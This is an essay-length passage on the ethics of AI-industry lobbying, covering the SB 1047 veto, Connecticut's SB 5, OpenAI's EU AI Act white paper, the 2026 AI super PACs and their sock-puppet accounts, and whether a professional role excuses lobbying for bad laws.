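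Lobbyists who oppose a proposal usually win, partly because most proposals fail anyway. Some critics of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, were not defending an AI company, and the bill's supporters lobbied too. The reasons Governor Newsom gave for vetoing it differed from OpenAI's reasons for opposing it.

The governor's stated reasons for the veto are weak evidence about whether lobbying changed his decision. He may have rejected the bill for exactly those reasons, but a governor who gave in to companies would be unlikely to say so and could find a respectable reason to give instead. Earlier drafts of the veto message, or testimony from staff about how he was leaning before the companies wrote to him, would be much better evidence.

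The companies' opposition probably raised the chance of a veto, since a governor has to care about predictions that an important industry will leave his state. The evidence doesn't show by how much, or that Newsom would otherwise have signed. Lobbyists had a better-documented effect on the August amendments, several of which match requests in Anthropic's letter.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Industry groups asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto an AI bill, but he signed it. Legislators had been trying to pass an AI law for years. In 2025, SB 2, a broad bill by Senator James Maroney, had passed the Senate but failed because Lamont threatened to veto it. Lamont had long worried that too much regulation would hurt business, CT Mirror (2026) reported, so business groups may not have needed to change his mind.

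Maroney's next attempt was SB 5. At a hearing on 4 March 2026, CCIA, the technology trade group that campaigns for preemption, opposed it. A union, SEIU 32BJ, supported it but wanted workers harmed by AI decisions to be able to sue. On 16 March the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee voted for a rewritten text that incorporated stakeholder feedback, according to its *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). In a letter on 6 April, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026), another trade group, asked Maroney to make the bill more specific and align it with emerging national standards.

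On 21 April Maroney replaced the bill's whole text on the Senate floor. The new version included parts of two bills that Lamont had backed, one on a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test products under lighter rules, and one on young people's use of social media and chatbots. It also left out most of the new duties for ordinary businesses that had stopped earlier bills. Some Republicans complained that they had no time to read the new version, and others argued that AI was too new to regulate or that Congress should regulate it. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4.

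The House then passed the bill on 1 May by 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). On 7 May CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it on 27 May. Lamont said that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing", as quoted in WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026).

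The law covers much more than advanced AI. Employers will have to tell job applicants and staff when software substantially influences a decision about them. Companion chatbots must have procedures for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, and social media companies face new limits on what they show minors. The duties start on different dates between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *SB 5*.

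Connecticut's law forbids developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let staff report such risks anonymously inside the company. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Legislation*, whereas a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million or more. Connecticut's law required far less of AI developers, so they had less reason to fight it.

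The lobbying did not fail completely, either. CBIA, the state's main business association, opposed the employment sections. Its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) took credit for protecting trade secrets and for having the attorney general enforce those sections, the opposite of what SEIU 32BJ had requested. CBIA also said it had worked with lawmakers to limit the whistleblower clauses to frontier developers, and that the final version capped the penalties. The final law is consistent with these claims. But a business association has a reason to tell its members that it got results, and legislators might have preferred enforcement by the attorney general anyway.

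The biggest change between 2025 and 2026 was that Governor Lamont went from threatening a veto to helping write the bill, much as Baumgartner and colleagues' results on the president would suggest. He may have changed his mind because Congress had done little, because the bill now contained his own proposals, or because it dropped duties that businesses disliked. If the last reason was decisive, years of business opposition had already weakened the bill before CCIA asked him to veto it.

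### A worked example

The difference a lobbyist makes depends both on how much they affect the vote and on what the rule would have done.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening without a safety rule and a 0.6 per cent chance with it. A lobbying campaign raises the chance that the rule fails from 40 to 50 per cent. The added risk is

(50% − 40%) × (1% − 0.6%) = 0.1 × 0.4 percentage points = 0.04 percentage points.

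The overall chance of catastrophe goes from 0.76 to 0.80 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the campaign causes an expected four deaths, even though by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. The answer depends heavily on how well the rule works:

| Chance of catastrophe with the rule | Change in risk due to lobbying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | +0.04 points | 4 more |
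| 0.95% | +0.005 points | 0.5 more |
| 1.2% | −0.02 points | 2 fewer |

In the last row, the rule is counterproductive, perhaps because it makes developers spend time on paperwork instead of testing. The campaign that defeats it therefore makes people safer. The lobbying is equally effective in all three rows, so a study that measured only its effect on the vote would produce the same result for each.

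Someone deciding whether to join the campaign will not know which row she is in. If she gives the first row a 50 per cent chance, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent, then on average the rule would reduce the risk by 0.175 points. The campaign would therefore add 0.0175 points to the risk, or 1.75 expected deaths. She can treat the effect as zero only if she thinks the rule is likely enough to backfire, or would do enough harm if it did, to cancel out the chance that it works.

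The calculation leaves out any harm the rule would do, such as delaying a useful medical system, which could also lead to deaths. It also treats the rule's defeat as permanent. If the 1 per cent is a yearly risk and the legislature passes an equally good rule a year later, the campaign adds only one year's risk. California passed SB 53 a year after the SB 1047 veto, but SB 53 is weaker, so it only partly makes up for the loss of the earlier bill.

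Each person who works on a lobbying campaign contributes only part of its effect. The 13 points Meng and Rode found were the net result of lobbying by many companies. They also found diminishing returns, as emLab notes, so the twentieth lobbyist on a campaign probably changes the odds less than the second. A lobbyist's own effect could be close to zero if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good. On Kutz's view she would still be accountable for taking part, but no one could accuse her of making the catastrophe much more likely.

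### Trying and failing

Nina and Petra are invented lobbyists in neighbouring states. Each wants her governor to veto the same safety rule, and each sends her governor the same memo, which leaves out a test result she knows is important. Nina's governor reads the memo and vetoes the rule. Petra's governor has already promised to sign it, and does. A year later, several people in Nina's state die because of a fault that the rule would have caught.

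The two women did the same thing for the same reasons, and neither controlled what her governor had promised, yet many people would blame Nina more. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. People seem to deserve blame only for what they control, but we often blame them for results they don't control. Thomas Nagel, who began the modern debate with Bernard Williams in the 1970s, gave the example of a driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child who runs into the road. An equally careless driver may kill no one because no child runs in front of him.

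One response is to accept moral luck. Nina helped cause several deaths and Petra did not, and what a person has done includes the results. Criminal law likewise often punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. The opposite response is that results seem to matter only because they are usually good evidence of how dangerously someone acted, and here they add no evidence because the memos were identical.

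Michael Zimmerman offers a compromise. He imagines two people who each shoot at a victim, but a bird flies into the path of one bullet. The one who kills his victim is responsible for more things, including a death, but he is not more to blame. By the same reasoning, Nina is responsible for more than Petra. She may owe the victims' families an explanation, and she should help restore the rule. But she is no worse a person than Petra, and her decision to send the memo was no worse. On Gardner's account, Petra is not complicit in any later harm, because her memo contributed nothing to it, but she still tried to mislead a governor.

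Zimmerman's view is especially plausible for rare catastrophes. If the risk without a rule is 1 per cent and blame depended on results, about 99 in 100 lobbyists who defeated such a rule would escape blame, and an unlucky few would bear an enormous amount. It makes more sense to judge each lobbyist by the risk she had reason to expect when she acted, as Lepora and Goodin do.

Some failed attempts are still less bad than successful ones. If Petra had known that her governor had promised to sign, and had sent the memo only because her employer wanted a copy on file, she would have expected to add almost no risk. She would then be less to blame than Nina for endangering people, though just as dishonest. CCIA's veto request in Connecticut was similarly unlikely to succeed, because both houses had passed SB 5 by large majorities and Governor Lamont had already endorsed it. Even someone who thinks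 the request was wrong should accept that it put few people in danger. Sending the same letter to an undecided governor would have been more serious.

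## Honest argument, deception and pressure: the EU AI Act and the 2026 elections

A lobbyist who writes to an undecided governor can send him sound reasons, a false statistic or a hint about campaign money. If he then vetoes a good safety rule, how much responsibility each of them bears depends on which she sent. His veto is an intervening choice, which reduces her responsibility only to the extent that it was free and informed, and some methods of lobbying work by making the choice less free or less informed.

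### From reasons to threats

Ruth is a transport minister deciding whether to make ferries carry more lifeboats. Owen lobbies for a ferry company that opposes the rule.

If Owen argues honestly, he tells Ruth that more lifeboats would make the ferries top-heavy, shows her the engineers' calculations and says who pays him. She can check the figures, ask the seafarers' union and allow for his employer's interest. If she drops the lifeboat rule and people later drown because there were too few lifeboats, the decision was hers, and Owen shares the blame only if he should have known his argument was bad.

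If Owen made the calculations up, Ruth wrongly thinks she is choosing between a stable ferry and an unstable one. If she had no reason to doubt him, she did nothing wrong, and the loss of the rule is mainly his doing. He isn't her accomplice, because an accomplice shares in someone else's wrong. Similarly, a man who secretly swaps a nurse's medicine for poison is the patient's killer, not the nurse's accomplice.

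Owen could mislead Ruth without lying by showing her accurate calculations for the one ferry that would be top-heavy and not mentioning the nine that would be fine. Ruth would bear more responsibility than if he had lied, because a careful minister would ask about the rest of the fleet. But if only the company has those figures, the omission deceives her as effectively as a lie and is nearly as bad. Owen has no duty to make the union's case for it. His silence is misleading only because it gives her a false impression of what he did tell her.

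Owen could also hide who is speaking, by paying for two hundred letters from "worried passengers". This is astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Every argument in the letters might be sound, and Ruth can still judge them as well as before. But she can't judge how many passengers agree with them, so Owen is responsible for whatever weight she gives to that number.

Finally, he could tell her that the company will pay for her opponent's next campaign if she goes ahead. Ruth is now fully informed, but he has given her a reason to drop the rule that has nothing to do with lifeboats. A threat like this shifts less responsibility from her to him than a lie would, because she knows she is giving in, and standing up to some pressure is part of holding office. But her blame doesn't reduce Owen's, and both of them can deserve a lot of it.

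If the rule would make a route unprofitable and force the company to close it, Owen is giving Ruth a warning she needs. If the company would close a profitable route to punish her, he is threatening her. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London in May 2023 that the company could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said that it had no plans to leave. His remark was in form a warning, because it was about being unable to comply. But warnings also have to be accurate, because one that exaggerates the chance of leaving misleads officials even if nobody means it as a threat.

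Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave a different kind of warning in a memo to possible presidential candidates. He wrote that a moratorium on data centres might prove to be the 2028 equivalent of having voted for the Iraq war in 2002 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, relaying a Politico report, says the memo went to about six possible candidates and some members of Congress, and that OpenAI declined to comment on it. Predicting that a policy will look like a historic mistake is a warning, but it would become a threat if the person making the prediction planned to fund attacks on politicians who backed the policy.

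### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU AI Act's strictest duties, which include traceability and human oversight, fall on systems classed as "high-risk". In 2022 European lawmakers were deciding whether that class should include general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees were concerned that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk.

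In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it in June 2023. The table compares what OpenAI asked for with what Perrigo reported about the text the European Parliament approved that month.

| Request | OpenAI's reason | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that forbid high-risk uses, check for misuse and act on it | The draft rewarded providers for not looking for misuse | No longer treated these systems as inherently high-risk, but put a smaller set of duties on foundation models |
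| Drop a clause making systems high-risk if their text could pass as human | Another article already required labelling | Clause gone |
| Cover only uses in hiring and education that materially affect people | Drafting job adverts or exam questions is low-risk | Exemption for systems that merely assist decisions |
| No new assessment for updates that improve safety | Assessments would delay fixes | No outcome reported |
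| Add new high-risk uses quickly, and remove safe ones | Capabilities were changing | No outcome reported |

The first request contained OpenAI's best argument. Under the draft, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, but it lost this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system. A provider could therefore keep the exemption by never investigating misuse, and OpenAI was right that this was a bad incentive. It also disclosed its own interest by telling officials it feared the rules would cover all its general-purpose systems. The officials could weigh the argument for themselves, as Ruth could weigh genuine calculations.

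OpenAI's criticism was stronger than its proposed replacement, which asked for "reasonable" precautions and left providers to make their own assessments. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the white paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". Others had already argued against such exemptions. The Future of Life Institute (2022), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned that businesses using a general-purpose system would then have to make it compliant themselves, which might be impossible for a small firm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) for sharing the duties along the supply chain. Officials who accepted OpenAI's view therefore had the opposing arguments available.

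"They got what they asked for", Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. This is true of the clause about human-seeming text, but it is unclear how much the white paper contributed. Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same thing, and the trade associations' *Joint Industry Statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (BSA, 2022) came out in the same month. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that ChatGPT, released that November, also took EU legislators by surprise. Perrigo calls the June text final, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states.

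A later meeting is a better test of deception by omission. In March 2023 an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that the company could instruct its AI to refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. That was true, but as Perrigo notes, users could get round such refusals with the right prompts, known as jailbreaks. An official who left thinking that the refusals were reliable had a false impression. However, the only account of the meeting is the Commission's own record, which may have left out a caveat, and jailbreaks were already public knowledge.

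### When the private request differs from the public stance

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, and in the following weeks he called for global regulation in capitals around the world. Perrigo's article compared those calls with the white paper. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's views in 2022, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

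Someone can support a law and still want to change parts of it. If a restaurant owner tells her customers that the city should inspect every kitchen, and privately asks the inspectors to accept a cheaper thermometer, she has deceived no one. If she privately asks them to exempt restaurants like hers, she has deceived her customers, who reasonably thought she was volunteering for inspection. The inspectors know what she wants in both cases, so any deceit is towards the public.

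OpenAI's case lies between the two. It asked to keep its main products out of the strictest category, which people who heard Altman on his tour might not have guessed. But the white paper came eight months before his testimony to Congress and was about GPT-3, whereas he asked for licences for the most powerful systems. OpenAI also told officials in the white paper that AI needed "oversight and governance" from beyond the industry, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported creating the separate category for foundation models. Its later conduct counts in its favour too. In *A primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI promised to comply with the Act, and in guidance for its customers it supports the code of practice for general-purpose models.

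This looks more like selective candour than a lie. It was most likely to mislead voters, and politicians who had heard the speeches but not seen the white paper. A policy employee can avoid the problem by publishing what she sends to officials. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) later set a similar standard, that people should judge the company's policy views by what it says and does in public. The white paper falls short of that standard because it became public only through freedom of information requests.

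### The push for self-regulation

Mistral had already been lobbying for several months when France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties in November 2023. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), an opinion article in Social Europe by Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Mistral had opened a Brussels office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. Vranken says O played a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. O also helped to start an open letter, signed by 150 companies, arguing that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. A German developer, Aleph Alpha, lobbied the government in Berlin.

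Vranken's complaint is about access; he does not accuse Mistral of lying or of hiding its interest. By his organisation's count, industry accounted for 86 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, and 66 per cent of those held by members of the European Parliament. Even honest arguments can leave an official badly informed if they all come from one side. But officials choose whom they meet, so most of the responsibility for this is theirs. O's position was more delicate. If President Macron listened to him as a trusted former colleague and forgot to allow for O's employer, the effect was much the same as if O had hidden whom he spoke for, although he had hidden nothing.

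The three governments had their own reasons to protect European developers, but they did not get what they wanted. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most providers must also document the model and give the businesses that build on it the information they need, though openly released models are largely exempt from this. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that models with systemic risk form a narrower class. Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Codes remained as a way of showing compliance. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide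 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In the United States, the biggest change in AI lobbying has been the arrival of election money. Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial funding, announced in August 2025 that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and their supporters (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped to unseat a senator sceptical of cryptocurrency in 2024.

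Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave Leading the Future a combined $50 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group has one affiliate for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that its job was to run adverts promoting federal rather than state rules.

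The group's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. He lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote.

It is hard to attribute Bores's defeat to the money spent against him. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favouring AI regulation spent $19 million on his behalf, more than twice what his opponents spent, and that Lasher was the favourite anyway. NOTUS reported in *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

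The effect on other legislators may have mattered more than the seat. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would deter them from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a trade association that counts OpenAI as a partner, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". He said the signal is that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input can expect to be a target. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes a critic from the Tech Oversight Project who alleged that Leading the Future had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers. Leading the Future says it wants members of Congress who will pass a national framework.

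If Kovacevich is right, this is Owen's fifth method on a national scale. The important difference is that Owen makes his threat only to Ruth, while a super PAC has to persuade voters, who are free to ignore its adverts. Telling voters truthfully why a candidate's bill is bad is honest argument with a bigger audience, but attacking the candidate on an unrelated subject is not, because it hides the sponsor's reason from voters. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the attacks by a crypto industry super PAC that Lehane organised never mentioned crypto.

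A legislator who quietly drops a good bill after watching the Bores race can't put all the blame on the people who paid for the adverts, because she knows why she is dropping it. But if they spent the money to make legislators like her give way, they share responsibility for the lost bill, even in states where they bought no adverts.

Little evidence has emerged so far that legislators gave way. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign after the primary that future candidates would avoid the subject. In November, voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates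 Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Still, 41 of the group's 48 candidates for Congress won. Many had safe seats, however, and only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises.

### The method or the aim

One way to tell whether people object to a method itself is to check whether they also object when it serves the opposite aim. Public First, a network that supports stricter AI rules, put more than $63 million into the 2026 elections by its own count. Leading the Future, on the other side, put in at least $54 million. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, the Public First network's political group. Anyone who thinks AI companies and their investors should not use their fortunes to choose legislators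 has to object to both networks.

Public First mostly sends a friendlier signal. As Kovacevich described it, a politician who leads a push for AI regulation can count on the group's support. Promising a reward is usually less objectionable than threatening a punishment, because a politician who turns down the reward is no worse off. The difference is smaller in an election, where money that helps one candidate hurts her rivals. Guardrails Alliance, another pro-regulation group, openly uses punishment. It spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, and said it would oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A legislator who supports an audit bill only because she fears Guardrails Alliance is not judging the bill on its merits either.

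Critics who object only to Leading the Future must therefore be objecting mainly to its aim. That is a legitimate objection, but they then have to show that the rules it fights are better than what would replace them, as they would with SB 1047. Leading the Future has made this easier in one case. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that it endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, who wrote it. Its strategists may have changed their minds about the law. If they hadn't, they were punishing Bores for writing a bill they found acceptable.

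The two sides also differ in how openly they give. Anthropic's $40 million carries the company's name, as did the $65 million that Meta pledged to four super PACs before taking $25 million back (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026). A politician helped or opposed by that money knows which company to hold to account. But the pro-regulation side has "its own transparency problem", according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

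### Paid influencers and invented people

The clearest examples of hidden speakers come from Build American AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. She learned of the offers when an agency tried to recruit her. The staffer who explained the campaign to her worked for an agency hired by Build American AI. China's progress may well be a good reason to regulate AI lightly. But a viewer who doesn't know about the fee mistakes a paid message for the influencer's own opinion, and a legislator who notices many such videos may mistake them for public concern.

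A week earlier, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, had found that a Build American AI contractor was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. Lorenz and Johnston then linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". In June the group admitted that an outside vendor was behind several accounts run under false identities.

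The fake account "John Doomer" was worse than letters from invented passengers. The letters exaggerate the support for Owen's side, but a fake extremist can make officials unwilling to listen to the real people on the other side. Obsolete describes a post from the account that answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Anybody who took the account for a real campaigner would conclude that people worried about AI are dangerous.

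Blaming a vendor is a partial defence. Build American AI's managers did not deceive anyone about accounts they knew nothing of, but they chose the vendor and paid it to influence opinion. Once the fake journalists had come to light, the managers had good reason to check what their other contractors were doing, so ignorance is a poor excuse for anything that ran after that.

The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. If the allegation is correct, the payments hid from the public who was doing the group's work.

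### Whose voice is Leading the Future?

OpenAI published its statement on political advocacy on 1 June 2026, after employees complained about the super PAC. The company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It wrote that it "does not direct the activities" of the group or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it. It also said that everyone campaigning on AI should be clear about their views, be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing. The sock-puppet accounts failed that standard, as Build American AI's admission a few days later confirmed.

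The statement did not mention Lehane's part in the group's origins. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future and its affiliates. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and said he had no current involvement. Lehane has told reporters the same, adding that he was displeased with some of the group's tactics.

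Transformer also published text messages in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, described OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project and wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Leamer may have been wrong, or he may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, which would reconcile the statements. By his account, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it without a direct donation.

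Nothing published so far shows that the June statement contained a lie. Leaving out Lehane's advice is harder to defend, because the passage was meant to answer questions about how the company and the super PAC were connected. A reader told only that OpenAI did not direct the group would not suspect that the company's policy chief had helped start it. The omission misled fewer people than it might have, because Lehane had discussed his role in interviews.

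Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If so, the company benefits from some of the fear that the super PAC inspires without having to answer for it. Similarly, the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer wrote that "personal capacity" donations let a company disown a gift or claim it, whichever is convenient. A disclaimer is the right remedy, and one OpenAI researcher was pleased that he could now show the post to congressional staff. It would work better if the company's lobbyists also corrected the mistake whenever they heard it.

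Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) quotes a message in which he told staff that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". That is the problem with treating such a gift as purely personal.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI has also been accused of pressuring its critics directly. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticised it. At the time it was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure.

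That October, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home in August. He said it demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California bill that Encode was sponsoring and the legislature was still debating. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston said the Midas Project's subpoena asked for its communications with journalists and congressional offices about OpenAI's restructuring.

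Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Calvin denied that Musk was funding it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the affair did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Kwon's explanation covers a demand for funding records, but it doesn't obviously cover messages about a state bill that had no part in the lawsuit, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was also directing Encode's work on the bill. The demand would not have deceived or threatened any legislator, but it could have affected what legislators heard. A small nonprofit that has to pay lawyers and hand over its correspondence may hesitate to testify again, and people may stop confiding in it. If critics stop speaking out for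 that reason, an official who hears only the company's arguments is less to blame for believing them. Company lawyers normally draft subpoenas, so a member of the policy staff would share responsibility for this one only if she had asked for the messages about SB 53 or helped decide whom to target.

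## Is it a defence that lobbying is lawful and part of the job?

A lobbyist who argued for a bad law may answer that it was her job, that she broke no rules and that the decision belonged to the legislature. This is the role defence, the claim that a legitimate professional role permits an act that would otherwise deserve blame. Lawyers rely on it when they defend clients they believe to be guilty, and most people accept it from them. For a lobbyist it runs as follows:

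1. Legislators make better laws when the people those laws affect can speak to them.
2. Those people, companies included, may hire others to speak for them.
3. A hired advocate owes her client loyalty, so she may argue only one side.
4. Opposing advocates and the legislators themselves correct the bias this creates.
5. An advocate who argues one side by lawful means therefore does no wrong, even if a bad law results.

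Clara is a lawyer for a fireworks factory. On Monday she defends it in court against a neighbour whose barn burned down. On Tuesday she asks a provincial assembly committee for a law that would stop neighbours from suing fireworks factories over fires unless the factory caused them recklessly or on purpose. She serves the same client with equal loyalty on both days, but the defence that she is doing her job is much stronger for Monday's work.

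### Companies as speakers

Legislators need to hear from the people they regulate. Ostas quotes John F. Kennedy, who in 1956 called lobbyists "expert technicians" able to explain difficult subjects clearly. AI companies know things about their systems that officials don't, and OpenAI's warning that a draft of the EU AI Act rewarded providers for not looking for misuse was useful to the Act's drafters. *Ethical Standards for Business Lobbying* (1997) treats business lobbying as a socially responsible activity that ethical standards need to restrain. But legislators' need for information is a better reason for Clara to explain how the factory stores its gunpowder than for her to press for immunity once the committee knows the facts.

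A more radical objection is that companies have no moral right to lobby at all. On this argument, only individuals have moral rights, and a company is a group agent, which can act and make decisions but isn't a person. The law may give companies some rights, such as the right to own property, because this is useful to people, but lobbying can't be one of them. Companies can't claim it even as a way of exercising the rights of their shareholders and employees, because those people can already write to their legislators themselves.

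The argument covers every private organisation, so it would also deny a right to lobby to the nonprofits that sponsored SB 1047 and the union that wanted a stronger bill in Connecticut. Many people can make themselves heard only by joining such groups. Even if a company has no right to lobby, it doesn't follow that its lobbying is wrong, since it might still do some good by testifying. If the argument succeeds, a lobbyist can no longer defend herself by citing her employer's right to be heard, but her critics still have to show that what she asked for was wrong.

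### What loyalty can justify

Ethical codes for lobbyists differ on whether loyalty to a client should be weighed against the common good. The code of the American League of Lobbyists, as Ostas describes it, required members to advance a client's interests "vigorously and diligently" and did not mention the common good. The Woodstock Principles, which a research centre at Georgetown University published in 2002, require lobbyists to consider the common good and to turn down clients who won't accept ethical standards.

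Ostas points out that loyalty can't permit an agent to do what her client may not do. If it would be wrong for the factory's owner to ask for immunity, it is wrong for Clara to ask on his behalf. Her duty to him gives her a reason to put his aims ahead of other people's only if those aims are permissible.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum similarly argues that a role can't create a moral permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. One of his main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who beheaded the king. Sanson could say that he did not kill people but carried out sentences, whoever was in power. Applbaum replies that the ordinary description still applies, because Sanson carried out sentences by killing people. If the killings were wrong, his office did not make them right. Clara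 is likewise asking the state to leave people without compensation, even if she calls her work client representation.

One objection to Applbaum's view is that some roles do change what a person may do. A boxer may hit his opponent because the opponent agreed to the fight, and Applbaum can accept permission based on consent. A defence lawyer may make an honest witness look unreliable because the courts work better if somebody tests the evidence. This case is harder for Applbaum because the witness has not consented, so the lawyer's permission has to come from the good that the whole system does.

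In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, explains when a person's role could excuse an act. The institution must do enough good to justify having it, the institution must need the role, the role must need a certain duty, and the duty must require the act. If the case for any of these is weak, so is the excuse.

### Courts and legislatures

The analogy with lawyers depends on someone else correcting the bias, and courts are much better set up to do this than legislatures. Most of the differences listed below come from Ostas.

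| | Court | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Judge or jury with no stake in the case | Politicians who may already have taken sides |
| Other side | The opposing party can answer every claim | Whoever turns up |
| Evidence | Formal rules, with cross-examination | Few rules, and rarely any cross-examination |
| Private conversations with the decision-maker | Forbidden | Routine |
| Remedy for a mistake | Appeal on a formal record | A later vote or an election |

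In court on Monday, the neighbour's lawyer can question Clara's fire expert, but on Tuesday Clara may be alone with three committee members who have never visited the village. In *Lobbying Ethics*, Nadler and Schulman report the same objection from Thomas Reese, a Jesuit political scientist and former lobbyist. He argues that a courtroom has two equally powerful lawyers and an impartial judge, while a lobbyist often speaks for powerful interests and nobody speaks for the public.

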